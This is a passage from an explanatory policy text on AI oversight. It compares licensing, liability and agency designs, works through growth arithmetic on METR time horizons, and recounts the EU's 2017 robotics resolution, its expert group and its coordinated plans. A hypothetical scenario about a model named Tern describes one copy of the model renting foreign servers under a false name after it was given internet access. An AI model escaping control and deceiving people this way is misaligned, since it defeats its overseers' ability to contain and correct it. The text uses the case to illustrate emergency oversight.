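The oldest of the detailed designs is the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, proposed for the United States in 2016. It would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe, but would not let the agency ban uncertified ones. Developers seeking a certificate would hand over their source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Liability law would give developers a reason to apply. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. With an uncertified system, they would only have to prove that it caused the harm, and could recover full damages from any company involved in developing or selling it.

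Liability works for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing €1 trillion of damage and its developer is worth €50 billion. The expected damage is €10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most €500 million, a twentieth of that, because it can't lose more than it has. Insurance has the same problem unless somebody will insure the whole trillion. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, notes that AI's known risks arguably strain the traditional liability model, and finds it unsurprising that lawmakers in the United States and the EU have turned to risk regulation.

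Whittlestone and Clark proposed much less in 2021. They wanted governments to monitor research, test products and warn of trouble, and to do much of this work themselves. They explicitly didn't want officials to have more access to companies' internal information than an ordinary customer would, though they allowed some confidential sharing about security threats. That limit made the plan easier to adopt, but it leaves out companies' internal use of AI, where the most capable models now do a lot of their work.

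Stix describes roles that a government could give an oversight body, either singly or in combination. A coordinator aligns the efforts of other bodies, an analyser gathers evidence, a developer drafts policy and an investigator checks whether companies and public bodies comply. One advantage of combining roles is that people who wrote a rule know what compliance looks like. But a large institution may adapt more slowly than several small ones. Stix also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so an early mistake can constrain policy for years.

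Anderljung and colleagues propose combining standards, reporting and enforcement. Experts from several fields would develop the standards, which could later become law. Regulators would learn about models from company reports, audits and whistleblowers. They could fine companies that don't comply and, for the riskiest models, require a licence for release and perhaps for development. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing existing models could be excessive.

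*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the national AI safety institutes into regulators and requiring three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the EU also uses. Data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a third would cover applications that use a licensed model. A safety board could order shutdowns.

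A data centre running at the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second would take just over three years to reach the other threshold, 10²⁵ operations in total. The second licence therefore covers facilities much smaller than anyone would use to train a leading model. Covering smaller facilities makes it harder to evade the rules by splitting a training run between sites, but it also gives the regulator many more companies to supervise.

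ControlAI would ban some capabilities in AI systems of any size, including superintelligence, escape from a test environment and the ability to improve other AI. The ban on AI that improves other AI would affect work already under way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A regulator applying this ban literally would immediately have to stop much of the industry's research.

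### Licence in advance or penalty afterwards

Penalties are cheaper to administer than licensing and leave more room for experiment. American Action Forum's *Which Policies Will Foster the Growth of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) argues more generally that governments should intervene only where the benefits are demonstrable. A licensing office must predict which models are dangerous, while a court can look at what happened. The office is also biased towards delay, because its staff get blamed for disasters they allowed but rarely for useful products they held up.

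A penalty can't undo irreversible harm, and the threat of one has little effect on a company that would be bankrupt anyway. Other industries accept licences for this reason. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A nuclear reactor needs a permit for construction and a licence for operation, which would correspond to training and releasing an AI model. Anderljung and colleagues add that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before testing, which is a closer parallel for the early stage.

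One objection to the parallel is that a medicines agency can judge a drug by the illness it is meant to treat, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by. A licence could instead certify the company's precautions, such as its protection against theft, its tests and its ability to shut the model down. This would be less reassuring than certifying that the model is safe, but an inspector can check whether the precautions are in place.

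Judged by expected costs, licensing is worthwhile when the possible harm is large enough. If licensing a model delays benefits worth €2 billion, and a disaster would cost €1 trillion, licensing is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably, so this calculation doesn't settle the dispute. But it suggests limiting licences to the few models that could plausibly cause a trillion-euro disaster, and relying on penalties for the rest.

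### A new agency or an existing ministry

An existing ministry already has offices, lawyers and powers that courts have tested. Stix nevertheless argues that building a new institution may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than using political goodwill to change an old one. The better choice depends largely on the function. A medicines agency should keep its authority over diagnostic software, but it has no reason to employ people who know how a model might escape from a test environment. Several ministries could share one team of model testers and each apply the results in its own field.

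Hadfield and Clark (*Regulatory Markets*, 2023) propose that companies buy oversight from private regulators, because legislatures and public agencies lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI themselves. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than the government and try different methods. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. The government would have to supervise the regulators closely enough to prevent this, which would require some of the technical knowledge it lacks.

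### Capture by industry and excessive state power

Regulators can come to serve the companies they supervise. Anderljung and colleagues think this is more likely if officials know much less than the industry. To prevent it, they suggest considering independent expertise, regular rotation of staff, and a waiting period before officials take jobs with companies they regulated. Some engineers will refuse public jobs because of the waiting period, since it restricts where they can work next.

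People from AI companies also helped write several of these designs. Clark worked at Anthropic when he co-wrote both of his papers, Hadfield had a position at OpenAI, and Anderljung's co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Licensing could benefit such companies because they can afford the paperwork and a new competitor may not be able to. That is a reason to examine details such as who pays for compliance, but it doesn't show that licensing is wrong. ControlAI, which wants far tighter limits on the industry, also proposes licences.

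The state could also abuse its powers. An agency with access to every leading model could pass secrets to a favoured company or to its own country's intelligence service, and officials could use a shutdown order to punish a company for political reasons. The agency's files would also attract foreign spies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system, would limit how much information officials may collect and the purposes for which they may use it. It would also add oversight boards and sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

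Sunset clauses suit emergency powers better than the agency itself, because a government hostile to oversight could abolish the agency simply by letting its mandate expire.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a model named Tern with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its data centre can perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so training will take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The company reports the plan, and the monitoring team checks it against the chip supplier's records. Under ControlAI's design, the company would also need a training licence, because Tern's training would use five times the threshold number of operations.

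Halfway through, the company saves a copy of the unfinished model. Public testers find that it is unusually good at discovering software flaws. Under rules already in place, this result means the company must keep Tern off the internet until it has improved its security.

Training ends in May, and the company puts 2,000 copies of Tern to work on its own research. To save time, an engineer gives some of them internet access. An inspector finds this in the activity logs, and the enforcement team orders the company to disconnect them, but one copy has already rented servers in another country under a false name. On Saturday night, the emergency team calls the company and its own foreign counterpart, which gets the cloud provider to suspend the account.

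The company wants to release Tern in September. Testers examine it again with its new safeguards and find that it still poses some severe risks but also has many safe uses. The company is allowed to sell access to customers whose identity it has checked, but not to publish the weights. Monitoring continues, and in November users discover that Tern becomes much more capable when they connect it to a new set of tools, so the testers start again.

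With only the customer access that Whittlestone and Clark proposed, the government's own testers would not have seen Tern until September, four months after the company began using it.

### Revising rules fast enough

Rules for Tern would soon need changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR expresses such progress as a time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. Suppose that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

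If a new rule takes t months to adopt and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the rule is adopted. If officials need 18 months to draft a rule, consult on it and adopt it, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 times and grow by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

| Time to change a rule | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
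| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times |

If the best models had a horizon of 25 hours, or about three working days, when the officials started, a 32-fold increase would bring it to 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, by the time they finished.

The calculation assumes that the trend continues at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Lengthening or shortening the doubling time by 10% would change the 18-month factor from 32 to about 23 or 47. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor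 of 2.3 either way. The factor of 32 would stay the same, since the error would affect the start and the end equally, but the 800 hours could be anything from about 350 to 1,840.

It also assumes that each doubling is a similar step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is more a reason to discount early progress than to expect a slowdown on long tasks, because the easy stretch is at the short end of the scale. There is little evidence either way for tasks that take people several months.

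A horizon 32 times longer also does not mean 32 times the danger. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models do worse on work that takes judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The factor of 32 is therefore a poor guide for a regulator worried about manipulation or bad medical advice. It is more relevant to cyberattacks, because a program can easily check whether it has broken in.

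Even a factor of 10 would be a problem for a body that had to return to the legislature for every change. The solution is to put the lasting duties into law and leave the details to the body. For example, legislators could require companies to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, while officials choose the tests and revise them as models improve. The 2016 proposal for a US agency would have let the agency change its testing requirements with immediate effect, then hear public comments and vote on whether to keep the change. The legislature would still have to approve the agency's definition of AI, which determined how far its authority reached.

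## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for a robotics and AI agency

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. The first draft of the request, from May 2016, contained a warning that people might lose control of AI. Members removed the warning before the vote, and the Commission never proposed the agency.

### The draft of May 2016

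Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's text and steers it through amendments. She told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* that she was not a scientist. She had taught classical literature and run several ministries before entering Parliament in 2014.

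Delvaux's draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), was mainly about who pays when a robot does damage. Under the EU's product liability law, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a link between the two. A care robot could leave the factory without a defect, learn from its surroundings and then drop a patient, who might have nobody to sue. Delvaux proposed strict liability, under which the patient would only have to prove the injury and that the robot caused it. Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund would cover the cost.

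The warning about control was in a recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons for a text and has no legal force. Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control their own creation, and perhaps to decide their own future and ensure "the survival of the species". The only other passage close to the subject was a request that the Commission update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. An expert study for Parliament, published the following month, dealt with nearer-term risks, including those related to employment, privacy, safety and civil liability (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017).

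### What members cut and what they kept

The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), differs from the draft on almost every point that matters for oversight.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass human intellectual capacity | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Danger if people do not prepare | Loss of control, possibly a threat to human survival | None mentioned |
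| Human control of machines | No general demand | Guaranteed "at all times" |
| Research on risks | Programmes with short-term checks on results | Research into possible long-term risks |
| Later update of the law for more autonomous robots | Requested | Not requested |
| Agency | Commission to create it | Commission to consider it |
| Cost | None | Some, if the EU sets up an agency |

In October 2016, committee members tabled five amendments to the recital on control. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed deleting the whole recital. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the forecast of a few decades but deleted the warning about control and survival. Delvaux replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective" and kept the warning. The text Parliament adopted used Delvaux's vaguer date but, as in Voss's version, omitted the warning.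 That wording was already in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee completed in January, so the warning was removed in committee rather than by the full Parliament.

Nobody attached written reasons to these five amendments, so the motives are partly guesswork, though other amendments give some clues. *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a page on the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack, shows that Kallas wanted any future initiative on AI to avoid stifling innovation. Parltrack also records that Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member of the conservative ECR group, wanted to avoid over-regulation "at a too early stage". Both seem to have thought it too soon for rules. The committee also dropped Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity", which suggests that members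 disliked speculation in general, not only pessimistic speculation. But they kept an opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague, which Kallas and Schaake had also tried to delete. Nothing in the amendments points to pressure from companies, though amendments would be unlikely to show it.

The resolution gained some language on safety. Parliament called it essential to guarantee that humans control intelligent machines at all times, and asked for safety evaluations before new products reach the market. But the text no longer explained why control might fail. The demand for human control appears in the same paragraph as a concern that children and elderly people might become emotionally attached to robots. That paragraph would have given Commission officials little reason to think of AI more capable than its makers.

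### The agency, the register and the codes

Parliament wanted the agency to give technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to public authorities in the EU and its member states. Its staff would be regulators and outside experts in technology and ethics. They would monitor the use of robotics across sectors, identify best practice, recommend regulation and deal with consumer protection. Parliament also asked for an annual report on new developments. It wanted the agency to have "a proper budget" but named no sum.

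National authorities would have kept the power to approve products. A robot would have needed testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, and the others would have accepted the result. The agency would have advised these authorities but could not have overruled them. According to Parltrack, Delvaux also proposed that the agency award a "transparency label" to products that guarantee data transparency. The label would have given the agency some influence over companies, but it is not in the resolution.

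Even this modest body had opponents. Kallas, Schaake and Dzhambazki all proposed deleting the agency from the text, and so did Christofer Fjellner, a Swedish conservative whose amendments Parltrack lists. Dzhambazki's position is hard to follow. He rewrote the recital on control to warn of what could happen if people did not "closely" monitor AI, and in the same set of amendments he tried to remove the body that would have done the monitoring. (Schaake later chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code of Practice.)

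The agency might also have run an EU register of advanced robots. Each robot could have had a number, so that anyone it harmed could look up which fund would pay compensation and up to what limit. But Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body, so the register could have included a delivery drone but not a chatbot. The agency's monitoring was likewise to cover "robotics-based applications".

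This supports the argument that an early agency would have studied the wrong systems. Within about five years, the most capable AI systems were language models running in data centres, and the agency would have needed a wider mandate to deal with them. But the EU would already have had a staff of technical experts, whereas it actually had to start hiring after those models were in use.

Parliament annexed a charter with a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. No authority would have issued or revoked these licences. The one for designers is a list of instructions, which include building in kill switches, making the robot's decisions traceable, and getting an ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment. Several of these would be useful precautions against loss of control,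 but an engineer could have ignored them without penalty.

The agency would have covered monitoring and a small part of rule-setting, two of the six functions of an oversight body. It could have recommended rules but not made them. It would have had no role in testing, no enforcement power and no emergency team. Parliament wanted source code and input data to be available after accidents, but did not say who would investigate. It also encouraged international cooperation under the United Nations without giving the agency a role in it.

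The agency would have had technical staff and, on a lenient reading, a way to act through its recommendations. It would not have had access to the systems or a mandate that covered long-term risk. Keeping Delvaux's recital would not have created such a mandate, but it would have given staff who wanted to work on that risk an official text to cite.

### The vote and the Commission's answer

Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017, but published counts of the vote differ. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in Parliament's own database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, just over three quarters voted in favour on either count. The day after the vote, Heney (2017) raised the objection in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may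 bolster bureaucracy* that the motion could mean more red tape.

In a paper of 16 May 2017, the Commission replied to the resolution with a series of initiatives that its existing departments could carry out. According to the National Law Review, these would affect the rules on product liability and product safety, develop certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and fund research. Parltrack lists the Commission's formal response as SP(2017)310.

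The Commission had shown little interest in an agency from the start. While the text was still a draft, the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that Brussels sources found it far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem "very eager to create a specialised agency". Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, praised Parliament's work but pointed to existing work. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports his comments on SPARC, a partnership between the Commission and the robotics industry that also looked into ethics and law. SPARC was mainly an investment programme to help the industry grow, with up to €700 million from the EU out of a total of €2.8 billion, which made it a poor substitute for an oversight agency.

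Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, gave the clearest account of its thinking in *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth* (2017). He welcomed Parliament's recommendations but did not mention the agency. He thought it "probably too far-fetched and speculative" to assume a need to regulate human-like AI like that in Hollywood films, because existing systems were very far from human-like behaviour. The Commission was checking whether its laws on machinery and defective products were still adequate for ordinary robots.

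Viola described the systems of 2017 correctly, but his argument is weaker as a reason to have no agency, because a monitoring body could have told the Commission when that description stopped being true. His article and Moedas's remarks are not a formal refusal, but they suggest that no agency followed because officials doubted that more capable AI was a problem for governments yet and believed existing laws and programmes could deal with the rest. Viola promised a comprehensive approach for early 2018, and the strategy the Commission published that April did not create an agency.

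### The dispute over electronic persons

Delvaux's draft is best known for suggesting, as one option for dealing with liability, that the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". A company is already a legal person in this sense, because it can own money and people can sue it. A robot with its own fund could similarly pay for the damage it caused. The draft also allowed for people to pay robots for their services, with the money going into the fund.

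Parliament toned down the earlier wording on electronic personhood. The resolution drops the reference to rights and lists electronic personhood last among six options for the Commission to study, as a possibility "in the long run". A study for the European Parliament's policy department had already urged members to resist legal personality "based on science fiction".

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter asking the Commission to reject legal personality for robots. They thought the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal personality would suit a robot. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, and that one with the status of a company would still need people to direct it. Some critics also suspected that manufacturers would use a robot's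 legal status to escape liability.

Supporters of the idea replied that they meant only the limited status of a company, and that a robot, like a company, would not be able to marry or vote. Delvaux replied more cautiously that she was not sure personhood was the answer, but she was convinced that the existing liability law was inadequate and wanted every option considered.

The critics of legal personhood for robots had the better case. A robot has no money except what people give it, so personhood would compensate victims only if somebody had to pay into the robot's fund. Compulsory insurance, which Parliament had already listed as an option, would compensate them without creating a new kind of legal person.

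The quarrel was over one subparagraph of the resolution, and the agency had its own heading. The quarrel probably made it easier to dismiss the whole resolution, including the proposed agency, as science fiction. But it can't explain much of the Commission's response, because the Commission had announced its measures 11 months before the open letter.

### The agency idea after 2017

Parliament returned to the subject in 2020 with a resolution on the ethical aspects of AI. The draft by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, renewed the call for a European agency. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, proposed assessing whether an existing EU body could do the job instead, as Parltrack records. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The adopted text was closer to Séjourné's position. Under it, each member state would name a supervisory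 authority, and the Commission or another EU body would coordinate them.

In other respects Parliament asked for more than it had in 2017. It attached the full text of a proposed regulation, with binding rules for software as well as robots, though it no longer insisted on a new institution to apply them. High-risk systems would have to pass an assessment before use, and people would have to be able to regain control of them, if necessary by shutting them down.

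The case for a new institution continued in academic work. A 2021 study by Stix, who had earlier coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, set out the roles an oversight body could play. In her terms, the agency proposed in 2017 would have been mostly an analyser, with a small part in developing policy and no power to investigate. Stix favoured building new institutions, while the Commission preferred to use existing ones. In 2024 the EU created a central body for AI as part of the Commission rather than as a separate agency.

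## The EU's coordinated plans and expert group, 2018 to 2021

The Commission chose to coordinate national plans rather than propose the agency that Parliament had asked for in 2017. It set common goals, asked national governments to write their own strategies, and paid for part of the work from the EU budget. EU officials call this the open method of coordination. Governments compare their results, but nobody can penalise one that falls short. The method suited the EU's limited powers in industrial policy and research, where the treaties mostly limit it to coordinating or supporting what member states do.

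### The declaration and strategy of April 2018

On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. The four remaining members, Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia, had joined by July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The signatories agreed to work together on competitiveness and on the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that AI raises. HIIG's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), a commentary from a Berlin research institute, calls the declaration an "informal agreement" that hardly anyone noticed. The press was busy with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate that day.

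The European Commission's strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), followed two weeks later. Its three aims were to raise investment and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare workers and schools for change, and to ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission wanted the EU to be "ahead of technological developments in AI". The strategy's examples were systems already in use, such as Danish software that helps emergency services recognise a cardiac arrest from a caller's voice.

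Much of the strategy was about catching up with Asia and North America. Private investment in AI in 2016 was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission estimated that public and private investment in AI research and development in the EU had reached €4–5 billion in 2017. It wanted at least €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade, which was four to five times the 2017 level.

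### The Coordinated Plan of December 2018

The Commission and the member states, with Norway and Switzerland, turned the strategy into a plan between June and November 2018. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) outlines the plan, and its long annex, *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), sets out who would do what.

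The Commission "encouraged" but did not require each member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels and measures to carry it out. It left the form and content of each strategy to the national government. National officials would meet at least twice a year in a group on digitising industry and AI. In 2019 they and the Commission would choose indicators of investment and uptake, and they would then check progress together every year. AI Watch, a new observatory run by the Commission's in-house research service, would supply the data.

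Most of the Commission's own tasks involved spending money. It would put €1.5 billion into AI research from 2018 to 2020, 70% more than in the previous period, and proposed at least €1 billion a year after that. It also planned up to €1.5 billion for large sites where companies could test AI products, €100 million for start-ups working on AI and blockchain, and about €35 million for linking genetic databases and building a collection of cancer images. Of the eventual €20 billion a year, about €7 billion would come from governments and the EU and the rest from companies.

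Safety appears in the plan mainly as a condition for public trust. The Commission's examples of undesirable outcomes were online echo chambers and a chatbot that turned racist within a day. It also wanted AI protected against hacking and criminal misuse, and insisted on human control over decisions to use lethal force. The Commission did not discuss harm from AI more capable than 2018's systems, so the people assigned to measure progress each year had no reason to look for it.

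### The expert group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outside experts to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, chaired by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The group was to write ethics guidelines first, and then recommendations on investment and regulation. It could advise the Commission but had no power over companies or governments.

The members came from companies, universities, consumer and civil rights groups, and a trade union federation. Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and the online retailer Zalando all had employees in the group. The Google employee was Jakob Uszkoreit, who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. Two members had thought a good deal about long-term risk. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher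 at the University of Mainz, had written about the dangers of building conscious machines. Unlike Parliament's committee in 2016, the group therefore had both people who understood where the technology was heading and people who worried about it.

### The passage on longer-term concerns

The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018 and asked the public for comments. In the first chapter, the experts listed critical concerns about AI and acknowledged that they disagreed about how serious some were. The last concern was headed "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. Such systems seemed very distant to the experts, but they argued that a small probability of very great harm was a reason to keep the subject under review. In a footnote on consciousness,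 they warned that people might create large numbers of machines that suffer.

The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019, along with a policy paper, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The experts kept the heading on longer-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote, adding that many people considered them unrealistic. They removed the warning about suffering machines. In the main text, they mentioned "unknown unknowns" and rare, high-impact events, and called for regular assessments.

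This cut was milder than the one Parliament's committee had made in 2017, when it removed the warning about loss of control altogether. The call for regular assessments was a small gain because it implied that somebody should do them, but the experts did not say who. Their own mandate ended in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks nobody had trained it for. That would have been a good time for an assessment, but no EU body was responsible for carrying one out.

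The rest of the guidelines dealt with AI already in use at the time. The experts set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They turned these into a checklist of questions for developers, such as whether a system has a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. That question is relevant to loss of control, but developers could answer it in private or not at all. In the 2020 version of the checklist, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, the experts tied accountability to systems that third parties can audit, but they did not create any auditors.

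### Metzinger's criticism and the defence

On the day the guidelines came out, Metzinger published *Ethics washing made in Europe* in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, and said they ignored long-term risks. "Ethics washing" means using talk of ethics to look responsible and put off binding rules. By Metzinger's count, four of the group's 52 members were ethicists.

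He based the charge on his own work in the group. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at Zalando, had to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their examples included autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. Metzinger wrote that the chairman gently asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Members from industry and others who wanted a positive vision then pressed for the phrase "red lines" to be removed as well. The subjects appear in the published guidelines as "critical concerns".

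Other members had a higher opinion of the guidelines. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, defended them in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a benchmark for responsible AI development. He also did not see the omission of superintelligence as a loss. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he had called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", and a distraction from the problems of existing technology. Metzinger conceded that the guidelines were the best in the world at the time, and that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

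Metzinger's account is good evidence about the red lines, because he was there and his co-author worked for a company. It is weaker evidence that industry decided what happened to the long-term passage. Floridi had no product to protect and still thought the subject fanciful, as did many AI researchers in 2019. When 52 people must accept a text, anything a large minority dislikes will be cut, whether their motive is commercial or scientific. If the Commission had wanted a serious view of long-term risk, it could have asked a smaller group to report on that question alone and allowed a dissenting opinion.

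The defenders were also partly right about what guidelines can lead to. The AI Act revived the red line against state scoring of citizens as a ban, but not the one against AI that people cannot control.

### Recommendations on institutions

In June 2019 the group published 33 policy and investment recommendations. Most concerned skills, data, research and funding, but the experts also asked whether existing institutions had the powers and capacity to protect people from AI's harms. They suggested an EU-level structure that could gather good practice, advise on risk and help develop policy. In Stix's terms, this would have been an analyser and coordinator. It resembled the agency Parliament had called for in 2017, and it too would have had no power over companies.

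They also wanted a strategy for member states to enforce existing rules on AI together. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), an audit of the EU's AI plans, found that the Commission never carried this out, although it mentioned the idea again in its 2021 plan. There was some narrower cooperation, such as the joint investigation of ChatGPT that consumer protection authorities began in 2023.

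The auditors found that the guidelines did not bind member states, or even the Commission when it spent EU money, and that no institution ensured that people applied them consistently across the EU. The Commission had promised to build ethics into its calls for research proposals, but it made no rules on ethical AI for the research programme that ran until 2020. Under the next programme, applicants had to describe the ethics of the AI in their projects. A group of experts wrote guidance for them, which the Commission said was not official.

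### The White Paper of February 2020

The Commission began to move from advice to law with a White Paper, a document that sets out options before a formal proposal. The White Paper suggested binding requirements for "high-risk" AI and almost none for the rest. A system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as health care, transport or energy, and in a way that was likely to cause significant risks. Software that schedules hospital appointments would not normally count because, although it is used in health care, it is unlikely to cause such risks. AI used for recruitment or remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission proposed that national authorities cooperate on oversight within a European framework, and it did not propose an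 EU agency.

Regulating by use lets officials connect new duties to existing rules for cars or medical devices, and leave small companies with harmless products alone. It also fits the argument that harm depends more on where people use a system than on the system itself. Its weakness is that someone must know the use in advance.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this problem in June 2020 in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The Centre supported the general approach but warned that the two tests work only for narrow systems that belong to one sector. A personal assistant or a cybersecurity tool might work in many sectors and "evade regulatory scrutiny", even though it posed more risk than a system confined to one. In a footnote, the Centre cited GPT-3, then weeks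 old, as a sign that AI was becoming more general. It accurately predicted the difficulty that EU legislators had with ChatGPT less than three years later.

Its other main objection was to the word "likely". Catastrophes are usually unlikely, and risk assessors normally multiply the probability of harm by its severity. Suppose one system has a 50% chance each year of causing €100,000 of damage, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €10 billion. Only the first is likely to do harm, but its expected damage is €50,000 a year, against €1 million for the second. The Centre's own example was AI in a nuclear power plant, which might not be classed as high-risk because an accident is unlikely.

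The Centre also wanted independent checks before high-risk systems reached the market, because it considered companies' self-assessments insufficient. It proposed a database of AI incidents, citing the safety reports that drug companies file with the European Medicines Agency and the nuclear plant incident reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects. It recommended that regulators consider how many people use a system, since a flaw matters more in an application with millions of daily users. It also asked for tests of how systems behave together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market, which no test of a single program would have predicted.

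These proposals would have helped with long-term risk, but the Centre barely named it. Superintelligence appears in its submission only in the title of a work in a footnote. Although the Centre's researchers were known for writing about superintelligence, it evidently judged that the Commission would respond better to discussion of nuclear plants and stock markets. This may have been good tactics, but officials reading the responses would have found less concern about loss of control than the people who wrote them actually had.

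### The revised plan of April 2021

The Commission published a second coordinated plan on 21 April 2021, the same day as its draft AI law. The plan kept most of the first plan's themes and grouped new measures under four objectives: good conditions for developing AI, excellent research that reaches the market, AI that works for people, and leadership in seven priority sectors (the environment, health, robotics, public services, home affairs, mobility and agriculture). The EU was to spend €7 billion on AI from 2021 to 2027 through its research and digital programmes.

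The plan kept its 2018 investment targets and still used a method that imposed no binding obligations on member states. It would continue to promote investment, while any rules for dangerous AI would have to come from legislation.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined whether the EU's coordinated plans had helped to build a European AI industry. Its staff reviewed the Commission's documents, interviewed officials and surveyed the 27 national authorities responsible for AI policy, of which 20 replied. They also sampled ten finished research projects and visited the recipients of four. The audit did not cover the text of the AI Act or whether the plans had made AI safer.

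The coordinated plans had uneven results, although they looked well designed. They covered much the same topics as the American and British plans and followed international advice. The first contained 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for member states.

| Task in the 2018 plan | Result |
|---|---|
| National AI strategies by mid-2019 | 10 published by the deadline, one of them British; 4 members without one in mid-2023 |
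| Indicators of progress, agreed in 2019 | No regularly updated set |
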